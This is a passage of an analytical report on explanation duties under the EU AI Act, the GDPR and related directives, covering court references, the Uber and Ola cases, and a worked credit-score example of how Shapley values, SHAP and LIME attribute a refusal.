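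### Whether Article 13 requires an explanation method

Article 13 does not mention Shapley values, counterfactuals or any other explanation method. Researchers disagree about whether a provider can comply through documentation alone or must make individual outputs explainable.

#### The case for documentation

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon, Hupont and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate between people who expect the Act to replace black-box models with transparent ones and people who hope explanation methods will help black-box models comply. The paper, by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans opaque models. Its example is software that supervises exams. According to the summary in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024), the software's provider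 and deployer could meet the requirements with comprehensive documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures.

The exam example may not apply to CV screening. An invigilator who receives an alert can usually watch the recording and see whether the student was cheating, so she can check the output without knowing what triggered it. A recruiter who receives a score of 58 has no comparable evidence. She can read the CV, but then she is doing the screening herself, and she still can't tell how the tool produced the score. The example supports only the narrower claim that documentation is enough where someone can check the output against independent evidence.

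Panigutti and colleagues also worked from drafts, and the Commission's original proposal contained neither of the two "where applicable" points. Other observers at the time read the proposal as being about models as a whole. *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022), a note by the Brussels think tank CERRE on an event it held, described "global" explainability as well covered.

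The later drafting history, however, mostly supports their conclusion. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required providers to use all technical means available under the state of the art to make outputs interpretable, and would have required that deployers be able to explain decisions to affected persons. Neither requirement is in the final Article 13. The legislators thus had proposed wording for a general duty to use explanation methods and did not adopt it.

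Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion from the final text. He argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally meet the requirement that outputs be interpretable. He thinks providers should need interpretable models or post hoc explanations only where an analysis of a specific field, such as recruitment, shows they are necessary. One of his reasons is that simpler models are often less accurate, though researchers dispute how often. CERRE published his paper with support from Amazon, Microsoft and other members, including two regulators. Companies that sell AI would benefit from his reading, but the paper states that the members are not responsible for its content, and his exception for specific fields could be broad.

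The weaknesses of current explanation methods are also a practical objection to a general duty. Nannini reports that Panigutti and colleagues found explanations can be unstable, have no standard evaluation method, and may lead people to rely too much on a system. If the law forced the provider to add an unreliable panel of reasons, recruiters might trust bad scores more.

#### The case for explaining individual outputs

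Nannini reads the Act as requiring providers to build explainability into high-risk systems. He connects Article 13(1) with the explanations that affected persons can request under Article 86. Article 13(1)'s reference to Section 3 makes this connection weaker than he suggests, but Article 13(3) helps his case because it covers accuracy in one point and information for interpreting the output in another. If error rates were enough to interpret an output, the second point would add little.

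Annex IV also requires the provider's file to contain an assessment of the technical measures "needed" to help deployers interpret outputs. A provider can conclude that the CV tool needs no explanation function, but it must record that assessment, and an authority can challenge it.

AESIA gives the clearest official support for explaining individual outputs. Its guide describes a system that awards financial aid to families. The agency would not consider the system transparent if the official in charge could not find out which specific criteria led it to grant or deny each application. But the guide's examples are less demanding. In one, an official notices that the amount proposed for a family is out of line with what similar families received, and sends the provider a query. In another, a doctor sees that an insulin pump has prescribed an unusual dose, acts on medical judgement, contacts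 the patient and asks the provider about it. In both cases, the provider's staff would have to supply the explanation after being asked. They might manage this for a few odd results a month, but could hardly do it for thousands of CVs.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer argued in 2023 that lawmakers and engineers mean different things by transparency. Lawmakers treat it as a means to other ends, such as accountability and protecting rights. Researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as an end in itself and to explain technical properties of the model. On this view, the retailer could use an excellent attribution method and still not learn that the training data came from recruiters who avoided older applicants.

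#### A duty that depends on the intended purpose

The text fits best with a duty that varies with the tool's intended purpose. If the provider intends the tool only to set the order in which recruiters read CVs, and they read them all, it may be enough to tell them what the score means, its error rates and its known weaknesses. If the provider sells the tool for rejecting low scorers with little further review, average error rates don't help a recruiter judge whether a score of 58 reflects the requirements of the job or the gap in employment. She would need an explanation of the individual score or a model she can follow.

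Providers could use this to reduce their duty, because they define the intended purpose themselves. A provider might write that recruiters must read every CV while knowing that its customers buy the tool to avoid doing so. Article 13(3)(b)(iii) limits this tactic somewhat, but it only requires the instructions to warn of known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

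### Standards and guidelines

In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) calls explainability one of the principles underpinning the Act, but adds that the exact techniques and requirements are still to be determined. The European standardisation organisations are responsible for much of that work. Their draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA listed it as under development in December 2025. Standards were still late when the legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, and following a draft creates no presumption of compliance.

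Two international texts from 2025 address similar topics. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for explaining machine learning models and discusses which suit different stakeholders' aims. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that can make an AI system transparent. A software company could use the first to select a method for its CV tool and the second as a checklist for its instructions. Neither sets a score that an explanation must reach or creates a presumption of compliance by itself. Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions in detail and list the other standards it used, so a company that used these texts would at least list them in its technical documentation.

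A single threshold may not be achievable. Schnurr points out that the same requirements apply to very different systems and uses, and recommends standards or guidelines for particular fields. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports that practitioners want something similar, based on interviews with eight European experts in law, compliance and AI development. Some interviewees complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and several expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to comply. One considered SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, too technical for most end users. The researchers had contacted 50 people, so the eight who agreed to talk may not be typical.

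The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. The amending regulation sets no date for them, although it sets deadlines in 2027 for guidance on other matters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, are a separate document. They concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and do not address what a recruiter must be able to understand about a score.

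Once the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 13, the amended Article 99 will require member states to take them into account when setting and enforcing penalties. The guidelines will not bind courts.

### Explanations owed to the AI Office

The 2026 amendment also created a duty to explain AI systems to a regulator. Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may "order operators to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". During inspections, its officials can ask staff for oral or written explanations. Neither power is limited by the phrase "where applicable". The wording seems broad enough to cover explanations of a single score as well as of the system in general, though it doesn't specify what an explanation must contain.

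The AI Office has these powers only over systems it supervises, which either are based on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group, or are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. A CV tool generally falls under the AI Office if the company that builds it also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the software company builds the same tool on a model it has bought from someone else, a national authority supervises it, unless the tool is part of a very large platform. In both cases the retailer stays under national supervision, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. National authorities also keep supervising many systems in sensitive areas, including AI in medical devices and critical infrastructure.

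A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it gives incorrect or incomplete explanations during an inspection that the AI Office has ordered by decision, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day until the company corrects them. The retailer has no comparable power over its supplier. The AI Office can also check what a company tells it against the system itself, because it can order access to both.

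The new powers have applied since August 2026, but the AI Office cannot use them to enforce Article 13 until December 2027. Until then, it can enforce only duties already in force, such as the prohibitions and most of the chatbot and labelling rules in Article 50.

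## The right to an explanation of an individual decision

Article 13 of the AI Act provides information to deployers, such as a bank or retailer, but not to the people they turn down. Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation from the deployer. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a human made with the help of an AI system.

### When the right arises

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the article and its recital. A person can claim an explanation if all of these conditions hold:

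1. A deployer took a decision about her.
2. It did so "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system.
3. Annex III lists the system, but not under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply.
4. The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
5. She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

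It is unclear how much the output must have influenced the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 refers to decisions "based mainly upon" it. If an official gave a score a third of the weight and an interview the rest, the decision would meet the article's wording but probably not the recital's. An applicant seeking an explanation would have the better argument, because a recital cannot override an article, but a court might still use the recital to interpret the article narrowly.

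The right also does not apply if the provider shows that a listed system poses no significant risk. Recital 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) confirms that the provider must document that assessment and that national authorities can request it. The affected person has no power to request it. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, so it should rarely defeat a claim about a personal score.

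The last condition depends on what the person herself thinks, so a bank cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that it treated her fairly. But she has to connect the decision to one of the listed harms, and losing money is not among them. A borrower who was refused a loan would probably cite discrimination or the protection of her personal data.

Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the explanation, and it doesn't require deployers to tell people that the right exists. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but that duty is in the postponed part of the Act. Article 99 doesn't list Article 86 among the duties whose breach can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros, so any penalty will depend on national law.

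### What the deployer must explain

The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", neither of which the Act defines.

The system's role in a decision presumably includes the point at which its output entered the procedure, what the output measured and how free staff were to depart from it. Suppose two banks use the same 100-point scorecard and normally require a score of at least 65 for a loan. The first automatically refuses everyone below that line. The second lets loan officers approve applicants who score between 55 and 65, after a phone call. Both banks refuse an applicant with 60 points, but her score determines the outcome only at the first. At the second, the loan officer refuses the loan because the applicant expects to change jobs soon.

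The officer's reason is a main element of the second bank's decision. No explanation method can recover it from the model, because it was not an input. A list of the factors that lowered the score would therefore omit it, so the bank needs a record of the officer's reason to comply.

The article is less clear about whether the main elements include the reasons for the score itself. Its wording allows a bank to argue that the decision is the refusal, that its main element was a score of 60, and that the bank doesn't have to explain how the model produced that score. However, according to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and "your score was too low" gives the applicant nothing to dispute. When a decision depends largely on a model's output, the main elements should therefore include the main factors behind that output.

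On this reading, a bank may have to give its customer reasons that the bank never received from its supplier. Article 13 may not have required the supplier to provide them.

The word "main" lets the deployer leave things out. With the scorecard, the deployer could hardly omit the missed payment, which lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. A model with several hundred inputs may have no main ones, because 200 small effects add up to the refusal. The deployer then has to group them, for instance under "payment history", and its choice of groups will affect which one looks most important.

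### How it differs from the GDPR

The GDPR right to meaningful information covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies can therefore try to avoid it by having an employee confirm each result. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition, so it fills the largest gap in the GDPR.

The two rights also differ in who must give the explanation. Under the GDPR it is the controller, which can be a credit agency if lenders rely heavily on its scores. Under Article 86 it is the deployer that took the decision. This works well if a bank runs a scoring model itself. If it buys finished scores from an agency, the agency is the one using the AI system under its own authority, but in ordinary language the bank takes the decision. The wording of Article 86 doesn't settle which of them must explain, so each could say the duty falls on the other. A court could resolve this by following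 the SCHUFA ruling and treating the agency's score as a decision in its own right, or by holding that a bank that queries the agency's system is also using it.

Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide for it elsewhere. If a model refuses a loan by itself, the applicant has to rely on the GDPR, under which the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*. If a loan officer really made the decision, the GDPR right does not apply and Article 86 does. The more broadly courts interpret automated decisions under the GDPR, the fewer cases Article 86 covers. A duty to give reasons that exists only in national law, as in many administrative laws, does not exclude the Article 86 right.

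Article 86(2) also allows exceptions under EU or national law. A statute might, for example, let a tax authority keep confidential how it selects returns for audit.

### Three difficult cases

#### An official who reads a risk score

Suppose a municipal system scores housing benefit applications from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be ineligible. An official sees a score of 82 and refuses the application. Whether the applicant can demand an explanation depends on what happened between the score and the refusal.

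If officials confirm nearly every high score within a minute or so, their involvement may be too slight to count, in which case the applicant can use the GDPR. If the official spent half an hour on her bank statements and took the score into account, Article 86 of the AI Act applies. If the official refused her application because it lacked a lease, and would have done so without any score, the decision was not based on the system's output and she has neither right.

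She gets the same refusal letter in all of these situations, so she would already need to know the system's role to tell whether she is entitled to an explanation of it. An office could end every request by replying that the score made no difference. The right would be worth little unless the office had to support that reply, for example with figures on how often its officials approve applications despite high scores. If they approve only 2 in 100 applications that score above 80, the reply is hard to believe.

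The score may also have prompted the official to read this applicant's statements more closely than other people's. The refusal may then be correct on the facts, but a complete explanation of the system's role would include the fact that it determined whose statements were read closely.

#### An applicant ranked eleventh for ten interviews

The retailer from the previous section usually invites applicants whose CVs score at least 70. This time it has only ten interview slots. One applicant scores 71 but comes eleventh, behind someone with 73.

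Recruitment tools are on the Annex III list, and losing the chance of a job is probably significant enough. Excluding the applicant through a cut-off is a decision about her, though the retailer might object that the recruiter only invited ten people and did not look at the rest. If the recruiter just took the top ten ranked applicants, the decision was probably fully automated, and the GDPR has priority. If the recruiter read the first 20 CVs and chose among them, the applicant can use Article 86.

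An explanation that covers only the applicant's own data would mislead her, because the main elements of this decision include the number of places and the score she needed to beat. The same CV with the same score might have got her an interview last year. The retailer could tell her that the tenth candidate scored 73 without naming anyone. It could add that another year of experience would have brought her to 74, but that would be true only if everyone else's application stayed the same.

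#### A patient and a medical device

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is limited to high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in lung scans. The software finds none in a patient's scan, the doctor agrees, and a year later the patient learns that he had cancer. The software is high-risk only because it is a medical device covered through Annex I, so he has no right to an explanation under Article 86, however serious the harm. The GDPR right doesn't help either, because a doctor made the diagnosis. He can still request his medical data under the GDPR and rely on national law about patients' rights.

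The result is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. Annex III lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that price health insurance. A patient can therefore ask about an AI system's role if it placed him too far back in the emergency queue, but not if it missed his tumour. The 2026 amendment leaves this unchanged, and medical devices stay in the ordinary high-risk regime, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes. From August 2028 hospitals will be entitled to better instructions from manufacturers, but patients will gain no claim of their own.

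### Whether the right applies yet

The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so on the plain wording Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the general date as unchanged, with only individual obligations postponed. The legislators also set a separate start date in December 2026 for two new prohibitions, on sexual images and child abuse material, and could have done the same for Article 86.

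An opponent could reply that Article 86 cannot work without the postponed sections. Article 6, rather than Article 3, defines "high-risk AI system", but it is in Section 1 and does not yet apply to Annex III systems. It also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so until it applies, either every listed system counts as high-risk or none does.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone. The new Article 113 uses the classification under Article 6 to determine when the duties begin, so it must be possible to identify high-risk systems before then. Recital 40 justifies the delay only for the obligations in Sections 1 to 3, not for Chapter IX. None of the amending regulation's 47 recitals mentions Article 86, so the legislators may have overlooked it.

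Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle because it exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that predate a cut-off date, until a system's design changes significantly. For Annex III systems the cut-off appears to be 2 December 2027, so every system now in use predates it. Article 86 may therefore have been in force since August 2026 without covering any system.

Two readings of Article 111(2) would avoid this result, but there is an objection to each. The first reading limits the article to the requirements for the product. Recital 39 supports this, since it presents the grace period as time for providers and refers to certification, which has little to do with whether a bank explains a refusal. But the article covers "this Regulation" as a whole, except for the prohibitions in Article 5. The second reading relies on the vague wording of the cut-off, "the date of application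 of Chapter III". Parts of that chapter started to apply in August 2025 and August 2026. If the August 2026 date counted, Article 86 would already cover systems first sold since then. However, recital 39 ties the grace period to when "the relevant provisions" apply, and the provisions relevant to scoring systems have been postponed.

The exemption will continue after December 2027. According to Recital 39, once one unit is lawfully on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also treats this as the decisive factor. If courts follow the wording of Article 111(2), decisions made with Annex III systems will be treated as follows.

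| Decision | System | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026, private bank | First sold in 2025 | No |
| March 2028, private employer | Bought in 2028, same model first sold in 2027 | No, unless its design has changed significantly |
| March 2028, private employer | First sold in January 2028 | Yes |
| September 2030, public benefits office | First sold in 2026 | Yes, because systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

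Neither the CJEU nor the Commission has publicly settled the question, and lawyers have commented mainly on other provisions. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, identifies the transparency rules in Article 50 as the provisions that took effect on 2 August. She also mentions draft Commission guidance on classifying high-risk systems, which will help determine whom Article 86 eventually protects.

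### Two references from Bulgaria

In November 2024, before Article 86 began to apply, the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the CJEU in case C-806/24, a dispute over an unpaid phone bill. The phone company Yettel had sued a customer, FB, who argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, expected a judgment by mid-2026.

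In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), a Bulgarian court asked whether a consumer may learn which algorithm calculates his invoices and which "elements and parameters" go into it. It also asked whether a judge can order the company to hand over "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm", and whether a court may make a consumer pay part of the costs if the company explained its calculation only after he sued. Several other questions had little to do with AI, such as whether compensation for ending a contract early should follow the promotional price or the standard one.

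FB's argument fails on the conditions of Article 86, even apart from the date. Annex III does not list billing software, and a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff according to fixed rules may not even be an AI system. The question about costs is more interesting, because a right to an explanation is less useful if people can enforce it only by risking a lawsuit. But the court based that question on consumer law. Parsa, a lawyer and researcher in Brussels, concludes more broadly from the case that automating contractual decisions cannot justify weakening fundamental rights.

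The same court referred the dispute again in July 2025, as case C-502/25. The CJEU rejected that request as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer and how the EU rules related to national law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The order did not interpret Article 86 or resolve the first reference. Smith still treated C-806/24 as undecided in May 2026 (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026).

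Case C-245/25 came from the same Bulgarian court and concerns a dispute between two insurers. A court expert had used software to prepare his report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) says the program simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the software was not intended for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his professional knowledge.

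The ten questions include whether such software is high-risk, whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm "for all the calculations and assumptions made", and whether the expert's own check satisfies the right to an explanation. The Sofia court also asked whether it may seek a ruling on provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act can cover legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects.

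Annex III lists systems that help judicial authorities research facts and apply the law, including systems used "on their behalf". According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading does not cover an expert's software. It suggests drawing on the SCHUFA ruling to examine whether the court relies heavily on an output that neither the judge nor the expert produced. The phrase "on their behalf" makes the literal reading less certain, because the court appoints the expert to establish facts for it.

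An expert's check may make a result more reliable, but a party who is told only that the expert verified it learns nothing about how the software reached it. Article 86 requires an explanation and doesn't mention verification or human oversight, although several of the questions assume that it does. EU Law Radar describes a dilemma over disclosing the full algorithm. If the expert must disclose it, courts could hardly use commercial software, and if he need not, the explanation would extend only as far as the software licence permits. The CJEU resolved a similar dilemma in *Dun & Bradstreet* by having the court see the protected material and decide how much the other side may learn.

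Smith thought that neither case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both had problems beyond timing. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending after the amendment. If the CJEU answers the questions about timing, its reasoning may also help to settle when Article 86 starts to apply. It could equally reject the case, as it rejected the second Yettel reference.

### Credit and platform work

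Two directives, whose deadlines passed in late 2026, give people more specific rights for loans and app-based work. These rights apply even when a decision is not fully automated.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer credit, Article 18 | Platform work, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Controller | Deployer | Lender | Platform |
| Does it cover decisions a human took with a system's help? | No, unless the human's part was only a formality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
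| What they must explain | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | System's role and main elements of the decision | Creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks | The decision, with written reasons if it is serious |
| From when | May 2018 | Formally August 2026, in effect probably December 2027 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

#### The refused borrower

Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal, though a review does not entitle her to the loan. The lender must tell her about these rights.

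The duty to explain risks goes beyond the GDPR's wording. Suppose the scoring model is less reliable for people who recently arrived from another country, because their credit histories are short. The lender could accurately explain the factors behind the applicant's score without mentioning this. If it also has to explain the risks of the processing, it should tell her that her score may be less reliable, and she could then offer bank records from her previous country.

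The directive treats the explanation as part of a right to "human intervention". A lender that answers every request with an automatically generated letter would therefore risk breaching the directive, even if the letter were correct. The consumer should be able to reach an employee who can explain the assessment and has the power to change the result.

This right generally covers consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. It does not cover mortgages or business loans. A self-employed baker refused a loan for an oven would have to rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated, or on Article 86, once it takes effect, if a loan officer made the decision.

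For consumer loans, the directive largely displaces Article 86, because EU law already provides for the explanation. If a member state has not put the directive into national law, the applicant generally cannot invoke it against a private bank, but the bank could still argue that the directive displaces Article 86. Courts should reject that argument, because Article 86(3) is meant to prevent duplicate rights and accepting the argument would leave the applicant with neither right.

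#### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested how far the GDPR helps people who work through an app. Most of the drivers were British, but they sued in Amsterdam because the companies' Dutch subsidiaries controlled their data. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in the drivers' favour in three cases.

One case was about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated because it suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not fully automated because employees on a specialised risk team had reviewed the cases. The judges were not convinced that this review was more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to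 explain them.

The other two cases concerned the day-to-day management of drivers. Uber's systems assigned rides and set fares, and Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, which it used in allocating rides. The court classified these as automated decisions with significant effects. The companies did not have to publish their algorithms, but they had to tell drivers the main criteria and their role in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the processing was correct and lawful. The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold that information.

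In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation and held it liable for 584,000 euros in penalty payments.

#### What the platform directive changes

In the deactivation case, the drivers had to defeat Uber's argument about human review before they were entitled to any explanation. They would not need to under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), which gives people a right to an explanation of any decision "taken or supported" by an automated system. A review by Uber's risk team would not affect that right.

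 The platform must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision.

For serious measures, such as suspending an account or refusing pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the measure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The drivers in Amsterdam, by contrast, spent years in court seeking an explanation.

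Article 10 of the directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. If platforms comply, such decisions will usually fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, which makes the separate right in Article 11 more important. But Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. A self-employed cleaner who finds private customers through an app may be one of them, in which case she would have to rely on that regulation's narrower duty to give reasons when a platform restricts or closes her account.

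## What attribution scores and counterfactuals say

When a model is too complex to read, a bank needs another way to tell an applicant why it refused her. Engineers usually offer a feature attribution, which divides her score among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the inputs that would have led to approval. Both can be correct about the same refusal and still draw her attention to different things.

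Suppose a bank lends from a score of 510 and computes the score like this:

Score = 600 + 40·I − 80·A − 60·A·D

I is 1 if the applicant's income is sufficient, A is 1 if she has past arrears, and D is 1 if she has no direct debit for her bills. Each is 0 otherwise. Because the last term multiplies A by D, having no direct debit lowers the score by 60 points, but only for people with past arrears. This applicant has insufficient income, past arrears and no direct debit, or (0, 1, 1) for short. She scores 600 − 80 − 60 = 460, and the bank refuses the loan.

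Nobody needs an explanation method for a formula this short, but it lets us check what each method reports against what the model does.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Applied to a model, it assigns each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score.

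The baseline is someone with sufficient income, no arrears and a direct debit, or (1, 0, 0), who scores 640. The applicant scores 180 points less. To divide the 180 points among the inputs, we start from the baseline and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Switching income lowers the score by 40 points whenever we do it. Removing the direct debit lowers it by 60 points if we have already switched arrears, and has no effect if we haven't. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

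| Order of switching | Income | Arrears | No direct debit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, arrears, direct debit | −40 | −80 | −60 |
| Income, direct debit, arrears | −40 | −140 | 0 |
| Arrears, income, direct debit | −40 | −80 | −60 |
| Arrears, direct debit, income | −40 | −80 | −60 |
| Direct debit, income, arrears | −40 | −140 | 0 |
| Direct debit, arrears, income | −40 | −140 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−40** | **−110** | **−30** |

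The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. The score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values is v(S). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the score when i is then switched to the applicant's value.

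*The Explanation Game* (2019) lists four axioms for dividing a total in this way:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes v gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for those functions.

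Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Symmetry requires the 60-point joint penalty to be split equally between arrears and the missing direct debit. A bank could always use the order in the first row of the table and report −40, −80 and −60, which also add up to −180, but then the whole joint penalty is assigned to the missing direct debit.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that three conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value, making a separate symmetry condition redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refuted this with a counterexample that uses one fixed order, similar to the first row of the table. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition added.

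The uniqueness result is therefore sound, but it gives a bank less support than it seems to, because it only covers how to divide v once someone has chosen v. Most of the disagreements below are about which v to choose.

### How SHAP and LIME produce their numbers

With three inputs, there are eight combinations of applicant and baseline values to try. With 40 inputs there are about 1.1 trillion, so software has to estimate. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, does this. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores by weighted regression. For M inputs, a combination with k of them switched to the applicant's values gets this weight:

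(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the model's output exactly for the baseline and the applicant. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights returns the Shapley values. For a linear model, the software can skip the sampling if it treats the inputs as independent, because each attribution is then the input's coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average.

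*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one around a single case. LIME creates variations of the case by switching off random inputs, and runs the model on each variation. It then weights each variation by its closeness to the original, for example with exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finally, it selects a limited number of inputs and fits a linear model to them, whose coefficients are the explanation. Using 5,000 variations, LIME explained a prediction by a model with 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

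LIME's coefficients depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME switches an input off by setting it to its value in the baseline (1, 0, 0). If the neighbourhood is so wide that all eight combinations count equally, the coefficients for income, arrears and direct debit are −40, −110 and −30. These match the Shapley values, but the fitted model predicts 475 for the applicant instead of her actual score of 460. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that almost all the weight falls on the applicant and the cases one change away from her, the coefficients are −40, −140 and −60. The fitted model then predicts her score correctly, but the coefficients add up to −240, although she is only 180 points below the baseline.

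Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing such settings by rule of thumb. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, note that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful. They suggest measuring how closely the explanation matches the model near the case and showing the user the result. Including this measure in a bank's letter would be valuable, since the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

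Developers can often use a rough attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A provider that finds a similar flaw in a scoring model can fix it before selling the model. Whether a word's exact weight is 0.3 or 0.4 matters little for that purpose.

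### The choice of baseline

The baseline (1, 0, 0) is a reasonable choice, but so are several others. The bank would have approved every one of these reference applicants:

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Arrears | No direct debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income, no arrears, direct debit (1, 0, 0) | 640 | −40 | −110 | −30 |
| Sufficient income, no arrears, no direct debit (1, 0, 1) | 640 | −40 | −140 | 0 |
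| Sufficient income, arrears, direct debit (1, 1, 0) | 560 | −40 | 0 | −60 |
| Insufficient income, arrears, direct debit (0, 1, 0) | 520 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

All four rows are exact Shapley values for the same applicant and model. An input always gets zero if it has the same value for the applicant and the baseline, so the missing direct debit disappears from the explanation in the second row and the arrears disappear in the third.

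The third baseline follows Sundararajan and Najmi's suggestion that a refused applicant may be better served by a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, so that the explanation covers only what she can change. That is sensible if she wants to apply again, but the letter would not mention that the bank used her payment record. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, she must be able to tell which of her data the bank used in the decision.

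SHAP usually averages over many reference cases instead of one, which makes the choice of reference less arbitrary but doesn't remove the need to choose. If half the reference applicants looked like the first row and half like the second, the attributions would be −40, −125 and −15. They would change if more of the bank's customers set up direct debits, even if the model stayed the same.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe the same effect in a larger model trained on simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the main reason for the low score. When the comparison was with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories were closer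 to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason was credit use. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that the Shapley rule does not settle which comparison is right.

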